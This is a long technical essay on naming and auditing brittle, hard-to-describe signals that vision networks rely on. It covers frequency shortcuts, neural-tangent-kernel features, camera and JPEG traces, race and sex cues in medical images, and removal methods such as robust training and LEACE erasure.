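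A signal in a particular frequency band can also be robust. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searched for frequency shortcuts, sets of frequencies that models rely on to recognise a class, and linked them to texture. Models with these shortcuts did well on tests that preserved texture and badly on artistic renditions. The results suggest that relying on them can also make a model more robust to adversarial noise. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the relevant frequencies vary with the data set, training method and architecture.

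Even a correct band leaves most of the signal unspecified. In the running example, "the finest 7,500 of the 10,000 wave components" doesn't give the strength of each of those 7,500 components. A band is an exact description only when it narrows to a single wave, such as a checkerboard, and includes the wave's alignment, which makes it a short way to write a template.

### Features from the neural tangent kernel

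Templates are exact only for linear functions, and deep networks are not linear. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) uses an idealised case in which a nonlinear network still splits exactly into separate features. The split is based on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one picture changes a network's output for another.

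1. For a picture x, calculate the gradient ∇_w f(x), which lists how fast the network's output f would change with each of its weights w.
2. For two pictures, take the dot product of their gradients, Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x)·∇_w f(x′). This is the kernel. It is high if the same changes to the weights would raise both outputs. As Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, derive, a small training step on x′ changes the output for x in proportion to it.
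3. Let the hidden layers become infinitely wide. With suitable starting weights and small training steps, the kernel then stays constant during training. If training minimises the squared error, the final output is f(x) = Θ(x, X)ᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y. Here X stands for the training pictures and Y for their labels. Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training picture, and Θ(X, X) is the table of values between all pairs of training pictures.
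4. Find the eigenvectors v_i of that table and their eigenvalues λ_i. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every training picture.
5. Rewrite the output as a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f⁽¹⁾(x) + f⁽²⁾(x) + …, where f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λ_i)·(Θ(x, X)·v_i)·(v_i·Y). The first bracket measures how well x matches the eigenvector and the second how well the labels match it.
6. Calculate the gradient of each f⁽ⁱ⁾ with respect to the pixels, and display it as a picture.

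To see what the eigenvalues do, suppose there are only two training pictures, and each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.8 gives both pictures the same number, and the one with eigenvalue 0.2 gives them opposite numbers. If both labels are +1, only the first eigenvector matters, and the output for a new picture is the sum of its kernel values with the two training pictures, divided by 1.8. If the labels are +1 and −1, only the second matters, and the output is the difference between those kernel values, divided by 0.2. An attack that can move each kernel value by 0.02 can change the output by at most about 0.02 when the labels match and by up to 0.2 when they differ. Features with small eigenvalues therefore magnify small changes, which suggests why they tend to be brittle.

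For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of two pictures, and each f⁽ⁱ⁾ is a template that follows one of Goh's singular vectors. The method therefore extends his templates to nonlinear networks.

Tsilivis and Kempe applied the method to handwritten digits and to CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes, using several network designs. They measured a feature's usefulness by how accurately it classified new pictures on its own, and its robustness by its accuracy after a one-step attack on it. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, a pattern that Singh and colleagues later proved under simplifying assumptions. Many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust.

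In the gradients for a photograph of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the picture's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Both looked similar across network designs. The useful non-robust features, by contrast, "seem random to human observers". This is some of the most direct evidence that a network can rely on functions that have an exact formula but no apparent name. But it is based on the researchers' impressions of a few pictures. They didn't test whether "dominant colour" predicts the fourth feature's values on new photographs, or whether a person could learn to recognise any of the random-looking features.

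A large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a readable or robust feature either. In the running example, the pictures have a variance of 10 along the sign pattern and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With enough training pictures, a linear network's first feature would therefore be the sign pattern. It would still look like static, and a change of 0.06 per pixel would reverse it.

The formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks, but it can be a good approximation for large finite ones, as Tsilivis and Kempe showed with two-layer networks of 1,000 and 10,000 units. Attacks they computed from the kernel alone reduced these networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, eventually to zero. But in the deeper networks they trained in the usual way, the kernel changed substantially during training. They also kept to fairly simple models because the kernel's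 derivatives take a lot of computation.

Each f⁽ⁱ⁾ is a share of the network's final output, not a direction in one of its layers, so a researcher who has already chosen a direction to label, such as a dictionary entry, would have to work out separately how it relates to these functions.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) removed the need for infinite width by computing the kernel from the weights of ordinary trained networks. In small networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, the top eigenvectors matched the waves the networks were already known to use. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, they matched grammatical features better than a standard analysis of the activations did. Both tests compared the eigenvectors with existing descriptions of the features, so a brittle image signal that nobody has described could not be checked this way.

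*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the designers wanted the network to learn. It associates shortcuts with the largest eigenvalues, so a large eigenvalue doesn't make a feature trustworthy. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) fairly describes the kernel definition of features as mathematically precise but of "limited interpretability".

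### Which tests a formula passes

When used with a computer, the list of signs in the running example passes the tests of prediction, separation and intervention. The other descriptions do less well.

| Description | Prediction | Separation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel template | Yes, by computer | Yes, unless it is a mixture | Yes |
| Frequency band | No | Only from signals in other bands | Removes everything in the band, but cannot add the signal |
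| Kernel feature | Yes, for very wide networks | Not tested | Probably, by following the gradient from one picture |

A band fails the prediction test because nearly every photograph contains fine detail, whether or not it contains the signal. Removing a band is also a crude intervention because it removes visible edges along with any brittle signal.

Even an exact template does not show which part of a mixture predicts the label. The formula for Goh's mixture does not show that fur is the predictive part, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the network relies on a brittle signal. The disagreement test for word labels would help here too. A researcher could compute the template's value on pictures that contain fur without the brittle pattern and on pictures that contain the pattern without fur, then check whether fur or the pattern goes with the correct label.

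The tests don't measure human understanding. Someone can use the 10,000 signs successfully without learning what they represent. The signs may be acceptable for detecting or removing a signal, but they are a poor substitute for a word when people have to decide whether a model should be using the signal at all.

### Length as a test of a description

An obvious objection is that being exact does not make a formula a label. The network's weights already describe every direction exactly, and nobody regards them as a label. If exactness were enough, the weights would count too, and there would never have been a labelling problem to solve.

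The objection is right that exactness isn't enough. It is reasonable to require that the description also be short, as measured in bits. The count has to include everything a reader needs to compute the signal from the pixels of a new picture, apart from general mathematics and software. Otherwise "direction 417 of this classifier" would count as very short, even though a reader would need the classifier itself to compute the signal.

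By this measure, the weights of a ResNet-50 are a description 800 million bits long, since there are about 25 million weights at 32 bits each. The formula for the kernel features fits on one line, but evaluating it requires the training pictures, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs take up about 250 million bits. The list of signs in the running example takes only 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text. Nobody could read it, but it is 80,000 times shorter than the weights and far easier to store, share and check.

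If the signs form a checkerboard, one sentence describes them: the sign is +1 where the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and −1 elsewhere. If coin tosses determined the signs, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the full list of 10,000. There are 2^10,000 possible patterns and far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one pattern in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A reader who accepts more errors can use part of the list. With 2,500 of the signs, the signed sum gives the right class about 93% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the full list.

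Description length therefore distinguishes two kinds of signal that both look like static to a person. A compact rule generates the first kind, and the researcher's task is to find it. The second kind has no such rule, so the full list is the best possible description. If a signal's effect depends on the rest of the picture, as Zhang and colleagues inferred for fine detail in ImageNet photographs, its description could be much longer than a single template.

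It is often impossible to tell whether a pattern has a short description. Suppose the 10,000 signs follow the binary digits of π, with +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0. Someone who knew this could describe them in a sentence, but the pattern would look just like coin tosses, and ordinary compression software would not shorten it. Someone who had only the signs would probably keep the whole list. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every pattern, so failing to find a short one never proves that there is none.

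## Signals named by their source

A list of signs that looks random may still have a one-line description for someone who knows where it came from. Similarly, lenses, sensors and editing software change a photograph's pixels in ways that are hard to describe as patterns but easy to label by their source, such as "saved as a JPEG at quality 75".

### Camera and file traces in visual encoders

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such marks in 47 visual encoders. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Some had learned from labelled pictures, some from pictures alone, and others, including CLIP, from pictures with captions. Ramos and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on the embeddings.

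In their first experiments, they changed the image files. They saved each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random so that the setting was unrelated to what the photograph showed. The classifier then had to recover the setting from the embedding. With the best vision-language encoders, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with one time in six for guessing. It also exceeded 80% when telling apart three strengths of sharpening and three amounts of resizing, where guessing gives 33%.

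Researchers cannot randomly assign a camera to a photograph that already exists, so they collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with Exif data, which records the camera's model and settings. A classifier could infer the camera from visible content, for instance if most of the bird pictures came from one kind of lens. The researchers therefore blanked out the central 95% of each picture, which left too little to recognise objects, and never put the same photographer in both the training and the test set. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% with some. This is far from reliable, but the classifier had only a thin border of each picture to work with.

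Traces like these can interfere with an encoder's ability to match pictures by content. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other things. All the encoders did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. An encoder that otherwise ranked the partner first nearly every time could do so less than 85% of the time. But "smartphone" may not be the right name for the cause. Nearly all the phones dated from 2018 or later and all the other cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the encoders could be responding to the camera's age.

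JPEG settings can interfere with classification in a similar way. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training pictures. Accuracy fell when the pictures of the wrong classes had the test picture's JPEG setting and those of the right class had another, and it rose when they reversed the arrangement. When all the training pictures shared a single setting that differed from the test picture's, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. A standard robustness test, which alters all the test pictures in the same way, would therefore miss the problem. (The harmful arrangement is extreme, since it requires a different training set for every test picture.)

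The reasons encoders keep these traces are only partly understood. Self-supervised encoders generally kept the fewest, and their training usually includes random changes to colour and sharpness. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with such changes, the classifier recovered the JPEG, sharpening and resizing settings much less well, and the camera settings somewhat less well. But SigLIP, another vision-language model, keeps less information about JPEG settings even though it was trained without these changes, so there must be other causes.

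All the labels in this study came from records and controlled changes. The linear classifier was trained on these labels, so it did not produce any names.

Ramos and colleagues describe the traces as subtle or even imperceptible but report no test with viewers. Mild JPEG compression probably makes changes too small for anyone to see, but their strongest sharpening adds three times a picture's fine detail on top of the original, which many people would notice. They also report no adversarial test, so none of the traces has been shown to be non-robust. Recompressing a file can change its JPEG trace while leaving the picture looking almost the same, so a classifier that relied on the trace might well be vulnerable.

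### Colour fringes that give away position

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, found their signal by accident while training a network on unlabelled photographs. The network received two square patches from one photograph and had to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They hoped that this would force the network to learn what objects look like. They left a gap between the patches and shifted each one by a few pixels so that the network could not simply follow a line or a texture from one to the other.

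They then looked up which patches had the most similar activations. Some matches showed unrelated things from the same place in the frame. These patches shared chromatic aberration, an error that occurs because a lens focuses different wavelengths of light differently. In some cameras it shrinks one colour channel, usually green, slightly towards the centre of the picture. The separation between green and magenta then reveals where on the lens a patch came from, and the puzzle is trivial once the network can locate both patches.

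To remove the cue, Doersch and colleagues took out the part of each pixel's colour that lies along the green-magenta axis, a = (−1, 2, −1). For a pixel p = (red, green, blue), the new colour is

p′ = p − (a·p/6)·a.

A grey pixel such as (100, 100, 100) stays the same because a·p is zero. A pixel in a green fringe, say (100, 130, 100), has a·p = 60, so the formula subtracts (−10, 20, −10) and returns the grey (110, 110, 110).

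To test this directly, the researchers trained another network to predict a patch's absolute position in the photograph. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always answering "the centre". With the colour treatment the error rose to 0.321, so the network lost more than half of its advantage. Some of that loss may have occurred because the treatment also removes real greens, such as the grass that tends to be at the bottom of a photograph. Choosing the best 10% also makes the network look more accurate than it is across all the photographs.

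In this case a very simple interpretability tool, the list of similar patches, helped with the naming by showing that position mattered rather than content. Doersch and colleagues then had to know enough optics to recognise the cause, and the colour experiment supported their guess.

The fringes are imperceptible in the sense that they are faint. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) reduces the cue by blurring only the colour channels, and notes that human vision is much worse at fine detail in colour than in brightness. Enlarging the picture can make the fringes visible, and people who know about lenses already have a name for them. No one has tested whether the cue is non-robust. Doersch and colleagues say the effect of their colour treatment is almost unnoticeable, which suggests that the cue is fragile, but they did not compare the size of the change with the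 size limit for an adversarial attack.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Ophthalmologists usually think it hardly possible to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, according to Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues in *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) showed that a neural network can do it, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. They trained the network on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. Its AUC was 0.97 in both groups, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

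To find out what the network used, Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, a kind of attribution heat map. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the maps were for, noted what each one highlighted. In the 100 maps for sex, they agreed that the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) was highlighted in 78%, blood vessels in 71%, and nothing specific in 50%. The maps came from smaller, less powerful networks than the one with the AUC of 0.97, so they may not show what that network relied on. Like other heat maps, they also don't show what the cue is, which could be the disc's size, colour or shape, or the texture around it.

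Later studies point to other locations. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.93 for their model. On photographs from another source, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, so they infer that the fovea is important. This is reasonable, although diseased eyes may also differ in other ways, such as the patient's age or the quality of the photograph. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, reports that a network built by Munk and others relied on the optic disc instead. Both findings can be right if the retina differs between the sexes in several places.

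Ilanchezian and colleagues narrowed down the kind of cue by using a different network, called a BagNet. It computes the evidence for "male" or "female" separately in each small patch of the photograph, then averages the results. A map of this evidence shows exactly how much each patch contributes to the answer. The BagNet did about as well as a more sophisticated network that processes the whole photograph at once. A network can therefore predict sex from local details, without cues that span the retina, such as the distance from the disc to the fovea.

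The remaining step is to describe those details. One attempt applied logistic regression to hand-designed measurements, which makes the classifier easy to interpret, but its AUC was only 0.615. The measurements evidently left out most of what the deep networks use. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) combines both approaches, using maps to suggest where to look and measurements to establish what differs there. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) presents work of this kind, led by Ipek Oruç, as a proof of concept for finding previously unnoticed signs of disease.

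Differences found this way still need controls, because men and women in a medical data set can differ in much besides sex. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan et al., 2025) used 2,967 photographs selected so that men and women matched on age, ethnicity and disease severity, among other things. Even with this matching, a label such as "darker around the disc" would still have to pass the prediction test with people who had learned it, and the intervention test with photographs darkened there.

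People can probably see the signal but do not recognise it. Discs and vessels are easy to see, so ophthalmologists may have looked at the cue for years without connecting it with sex. None of these studies shows that the signal is non-robust, and a consistent anatomical difference could be quite robust.

### Race in X-rays

Self-reported race in X-rays is the hardest of these cases to explain. Radiologists widely believe they cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray, and *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray model encoded significantly more information about race than human radiologists could read. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), networks trained on three collections of chest X-rays identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Networks trained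 on one collection and tested on another still reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, so they had no obvious part of the body to examine first.

They drew up a list of possible explanations and tested them one by one.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest parts, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
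| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

No recorded trait was nearly as predictive as the images. One result is less clear, because training on data with an equal distribution of diseases gave an AUC of 0.75. A smaller training set might explain this AUC, or disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest.

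Gichoya and colleagues also filtered the X-rays by frequency. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse waves inside a circle of a chosen diameter, and a high-pass filter removes them. With the low-pass filter, performance fell sharply only at a diameter of about 10, when the pictures were already badly degraded. With the high-pass filter, it stayed high up to a diameter of 100, where the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Testing different parts of the image did not isolate the signal either. In most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as all of it, and covering the regions marked by saliency maps still left an AUC of at least 0.67.

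They conclude that information about race is present throughout the image and at all frequencies. This is convincing as a claim about X-rays but is weaker evidence about what any one network uses, because they trained new networks on the filtered pictures, and each could learn whatever cues the filter had left. If race correlates with five separate signals, each test could find a different one without showing which the original network used.

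Later work suggests that networks detect race partly from how hospitals take X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), a 2024 study by Lotter found that recording settings such as view position, the direction in which the beam passes through the patient, contribute a great deal to the detection of race. If one group is more often X-rayed from a particular side, a network can use the view as a clue to race. Gichoya and colleagues had argued against such explanations because their results held within single hospitals, on single machines and across collections. But view position can vary on one machine and could correlate with race in the same way at many hospitals, so those checks do not rule it out.

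Hospitals can also leave recognisable traces in their images. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review, describes models that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 but had learned to identify which institution an X-ray came from. The right name for this signal came from the records, which listed the institution for every image.

Another clue is brightness. Sutariya and Petersen report that Burns and others could identify race from the number of pixels at each grey level, which ignores where the pixels are. This comes close to a mathematical description, since anyone can compute the counts without a neural network. But brightness does not seem to be the whole explanation. Sutariya and Petersen evened out the grey levels within small tiles of each X-ray and trained a diagnostic model on the results. A classifier could still read race from the model's activations with an AUC of 0.642, compared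 with 0.639 without the treatment. (The treatment evens out contrast only partly, so some of the brightness cue may have survived.)

Those AUCs are much lower than the ones Gichoya and colleagues report because Sutariya and Petersen trained their model to recognise diseases and only afterwards tested how much information about race it had kept. They had also taken several precautions, such as leaving out side views. Cropping the pictures to the lungs made no difference on X-rays from the same collection, but on another collection it lowered the AUC from 0.623 to 0.593, removing about a quarter of the signal above chance (0.5). They call cropping an effective strategy, which seems too strong, since it helped on only one of the two collections.

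A mammography study shows the same gap between what an image contains and what a model keeps. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a network trained to predict race reached an AUC of 0.951, while networks built on models of breast density reached only 0.79 to 0.83. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart carried over to other hospitals, but predictions of race did not. It attributes the race predictions to known confounders. Race predictions from X-rays do carry over, so the same explanation can't be assumed to apply to them.

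More than one sense of "imperceptible" may apply to race in X-rays. Some of the signal survives in fine detail that is very faint in the original picture. Overall brightness is easy to see, but nobody recognises its connection with race. Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether the signal is non-robust. Their noise test cannot show this, because random changes affect a signal far less than adversarial changes of the same size.

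### Changing the cause while the picture stays the same

In these cases, the best-supported names came from people who guessed a cause, changed it and measured the effect. For a direction v in a layer with activations a(x), the method works as follows.

1. Guess a cause, such as the camera or the JPEG setting.
2. Make pairs of pictures, x and x′, that show the same thing but differ in that cause. For a JPEG setting, save one photograph twice. For a camera, photograph the same scene with two of them.
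3. Calculate the change in the direction's value for each pair, v·a(x′) − v·a(x).
4. Compare the average change with its variation from pair to pair, and with the effect of unrelated changes of about the same size.

Keeping the scene fixed makes a weak signal much easier to detect. Suppose camera A leaves the sign pattern of the running example in its pictures and camera B leaves it inverted, so the signed sum differs by 600 on average. The sum has a standard deviation of 100 from pixel noise and 1,000 from differences between scenes. If each camera photographs 20 different scenes, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 318, and a difference of 600 could be due to chance. If both cameras photograph the same 20 scenes, the scene's effect on the sum cancels out within each pair. The standard error falls to about 32, and the difference of 600 is nearly 19 times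 as large.

Comparing unrelated changes helps avoid a label that is too narrow. If JPEG compression raises a direction's value by 5 but slight blurring raises it by 6, the direction probably responds to a loss of fine detail in general, and the label "JPEG" would fail the separation test.

A JPEG label that passes this comparison can also be used for intervention, because anyone can recompress a file. It can be used to predict new cases if records of the processing exist. A camera label is harder to use, because adding a camera's trace to an existing photograph requires knowing what the trace consists of. Many pictures also lack the necessary records. Most data sets leave out the Exif data, so Ramos and colleagues had to build their own collection.

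"Sex" and "race" are weaker labels still, because they name what a signal predicts rather than what causes it. Someone with the patient's records could use the label "race" to predict a direction's value quite well, but would not know what to change in an X-ray to raise or lower it. Once researchers trace part of the signal to view position, they can take or select X-rays with the same view and measure how much of the signal disappears.

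The method's main limit is that it can find only causes that someone has thought to record or vary. Ramos and colleagues tested twelve, each of which software can change or cameras record. If a direction responded to sensor temperature, none of their classifiers could have identified that cause. The method would also miss a cause that is the same in every picture, or one that always changes together with another, as a camera's age might with whether it is a phone.

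Testing combinations of causes makes the search longer. Ramos and colleagues varied four processing settings one at a time, but those settings have 6 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 216 combinations. If fine detail affects a network only together with the coarse structure of the same picture, as Zhang and colleagues inferred for some ImageNet errors, changing one cause at a time could miss the effect.

Researchers can at least check whether a cause is missing. They can photograph one scene repeatedly with all the recorded settings fixed and see whether the direction's value still varies by more than the known noise. They can also compare predictions made from the recorded causes with predictions made from the image, as Gichoya and colleagues did with age, sex, disease and body build. A gap as large as theirs shows that the list of causes is incomplete, but researchers still have to think of other causes to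 test.

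## Auditing a model that uses unnamed signals

An auditor may have to judge a model before anyone knows where one of its signals comes from. Suppose a hospital uses a network to sort chest X-rays into urgent and routine, and direction 417 in its last hidden layer responds to a signal that nobody can name. The hospital could ask the auditor for four things, only one of which clearly requires describing the signal in words.

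| Task | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Detect that the network relies on unlabelled signals | Neither a word nor a formula |
| Predict when a signal will cause errors | A formula that measures it, or a source label |
| Remove a signal | Neither, if the hospital retrains the network; a direction or formula, to remove that signal alone |
| Justify its use to others | A word or source label, and evidence that the signal is a good reason |

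### Measuring reliance without describing the signal

The simplest check is to alter the X-rays and measure how often the network's answers change. An adversarial attack shows whether small alterations can change the answers, but it can overstate how much the network relies on signals in the data, because some attacks exploit quirks of that network's weights. Filtering out fine detail by blurring can also mislead, since the network may do badly on blurred X-rays only because they are unfamiliar. Training a new network on blurred X-rays would not show what the original network was using.

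The disagreement test for labels is more direct, and it also works here if the auditor counts how many of the network's answers follow the signal. Counting them doesn't require anyone to describe the signal.

The original task by Tsipras and colleagues, with its strong coordinate and faint pattern, shows how much such a test can reveal. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence as log-odds. The strong coordinate is right 95% of the time, so it contributes 2.94, the natural logarithm of 95/5. The faint pattern's signed sum, S, contributes 0.06·S, or 18 on average. When the two disagree, the classifier follows the faint pattern if S favors that pattern's class by at least 49, which happens in 99.4% of such pictures. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures would give little hint of this, because the two signals disagree in only about 5% of them.

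The auditor can also test direction 417 itself by fixing its value at the average over many X-rays and counting how many of the model's answers change. This measures the model's reliance on everything that affects the value, which may include visible features.

### Replacing the network with a robust one

If the network relies heavily on brittle signals, the hospital can retrain it on adversarially perturbed X-rays. The hospital only needs to know how large a change would erase the signals, not what they are.

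Robust training reduces accuracy, by 4.4 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 tests by Ilyas and colleagues. The drop was larger on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports 74.03% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 61.23% for a robust one. Those figures are five years old, and newer robust networks may lose less.

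How much protection the hospital gets depends on the limit it trains against. In the running example, the network would keep using the signed sum if the limit were 0.02 per pixel, but not if it were 0.06. Robust training also does not distinguish signals by their source. A faint texture that marks early disease could be as brittle as a scanner's trace, and in that case the network would lose both.

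### Explaining one network's errors with another's features

A hospital can keep its ordinary network and use a robust one only to describe the ordinary network's errors. Singla, Nushi and colleagues did this for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, 2020).

1. They ran every picture through a robust ResNet-50 and recorded the values in its last hidden layer.
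2. For one class at a time, they marked the pictures that the ordinary network got wrong.
3. They chose the 20 robust features that carried the most information about these errors and built a small decision tree from them, with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row.
4. They looked for branches where errors were unusually common, and illustrated the feature behind each branch with its top photographs, heat maps and copies of the photographs altered to strengthen the feature.

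The ordinary network's error rate on purses was 30.9%. It rose to 41.8% on pictures where a feature that seems to respond to buckles was low, and those pictures accounted for 64% of the purse errors. When the network answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 20.9% of the time, but 31.8% of the time when a feature for dog collars was low.

Singla and colleagues point out that these features describe the data and need not be part of the network being inspected. Suppose the ordinary network recognises purses only by a brittle signal, which occurs in 90% of purses with a buckle and 30% of those without. The method would output a rule that errors rise from 10% to 70% when the buckle is missing. This rule predicts errors well, but adding buckles to the misclassified purses would not correct the errors, because the network does not use buckles to recognise purses.

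It's hard to say how much a stand-in misses in practice. Singla and colleagues counted the classes whose most important branch had an error rate more than 10 points above the class average and covered more than 20% of the errors. With one question per tree and pictures grouped by their true label, 59.6% of classes met this test for the ordinary network and 97.7% for a robust one. With three questions, the figures were 90.0% and 89.9%. Some gap remained when they grouped pictures by the network's answer instead (64.9% and 80.4%). The robust features may leave out whatever causes the ordinary network's errors. But robust networks also make more errors, which probably makes it easier to find a branch 10 points above the average, so I would not read much into either gap.

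### Using fewer features in the last layer

The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes each class score by multiplying 2,048 features by weights and adding the results. Wong and colleagues kept the features and refitted only the weights, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. For predicting a single number y from features x, the calculation minimises

(1/2N) Σ (xᵀβ + β₀ − y)² + λ[½(1 − α) Σβ² + α Σ|β|],

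where N is the number of examples, β lists the weights, β₀ is a constant, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The second part pushes weights to exactly zero. With about 20 to 30 features per class, the ordinary ImageNet network still reached 72.24%, down from 74.03%.

Wong and colleagues' method handles weak signals better than a sparse autoencoder does. It rescales all features to the same variance before fitting, so the penalty does not discard a feature just because its values are small. It also leaves so few features that an engineer can switch them off one at a time. For more than 30% of the sparse network's ImageNet errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer, whether or not anyone could name the feature.

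Wong and colleagues then showed people misclassified photographs together with a drawing of the top feature for the wrong answer. People thought the drawing matched the photograph in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. The other 29% may include signals that people cannot see, but people could also miss a match because the drawing was poor.

Sparsity reduces the number of features to inspect but doesn't make any of them readable. In another test, people saw drawings of five features that a network used for an unnamed class, and guessed which of three photographs the network scored highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for sparse last layers and 36% for non-sparse ones, compared with 33% for random guessing. But the paper's main examples show drawings from robust networks, because drawings from ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

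A network with a sparse, refitted last layer is also a stand-in for the original. In the sparse version of a toxic-comment classifier, words for religions and other identities appeared to count as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the sparse version's answer to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time, and the original's 62.2%. The effect was real but smaller in the original, so an auditor still has to measure it there.

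### Erasing a signal from the activations

An auditor who has an exact description of a signal can remove it and retest the network without naming it. If s is the list of 10,000 signs in the running example, the formula x′ = x − s·(sᵀx)/10,000 makes the signed sum zero in every picture and changes each pixel by only about 0.03.

More often, the auditor has activations from pictures with and without the signal, for instance from two scanners, but no formula. *LEACE* (2023) shows what to remove in that case. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess about which group a picture belongs to if, and only if, both groups have the same average activations. For two groups, its formula reduces to

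r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where x is now the list of activations, μ their overall average, d the difference between the two group averages, and Σ the covariance matrix. The expression dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is a linear classifier's score for the group. The formula moves each point parallel to d until that score is zero. Among all formulas of this type (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalise the averages, it changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the activations have mean zero, equal variances and no correlations, simply subtracting each point's position along d does the same.

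The groups can be "scanner A" and "scanner B", or the formula can use a number for each picture, such as the value of a template. Neither requires a word for the signal. Erasure does need a control, since almost any damage to a network makes it perform worse. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, and the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

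Erased information can partly return when someone retrains the network. After *LEACE* removed gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, the gap in how reliably a classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a direction's value is +1 or −1 with equal probability when a signal is present, and 0 when it is absent. The average is zero in both cases, so erasure removes nothing, but a later layer that squares the value can detect the signal perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on photographs of faces. After erasure, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the erased attribute on the data used to fit the formula. Small neural networks still recovered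 the attribute from new photographs, with average AUCs of 0.863 to 0.903.

Erasing a signal is also a problem when the signal correlates with the class, which matters a great deal for brittle signals because they usually accompany visible ones. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, (v, s), where v is +1 for a visible cat and −1 for a visible dog, and s is +1 for a brittle cat signal and −1 for a brittle dog signal. If they agree in 90% of pictures and both classes are equally common, erasing s with the formula above turns (v, s) into (v − 0.8s, 0). An ordinary cat moves from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0), so most of the evidence for the visible cat disappears too. The signal can still be recovered, because a cat with the dog signal ends up at (1.8, 0), which is easy to tell from (0.2, 0).

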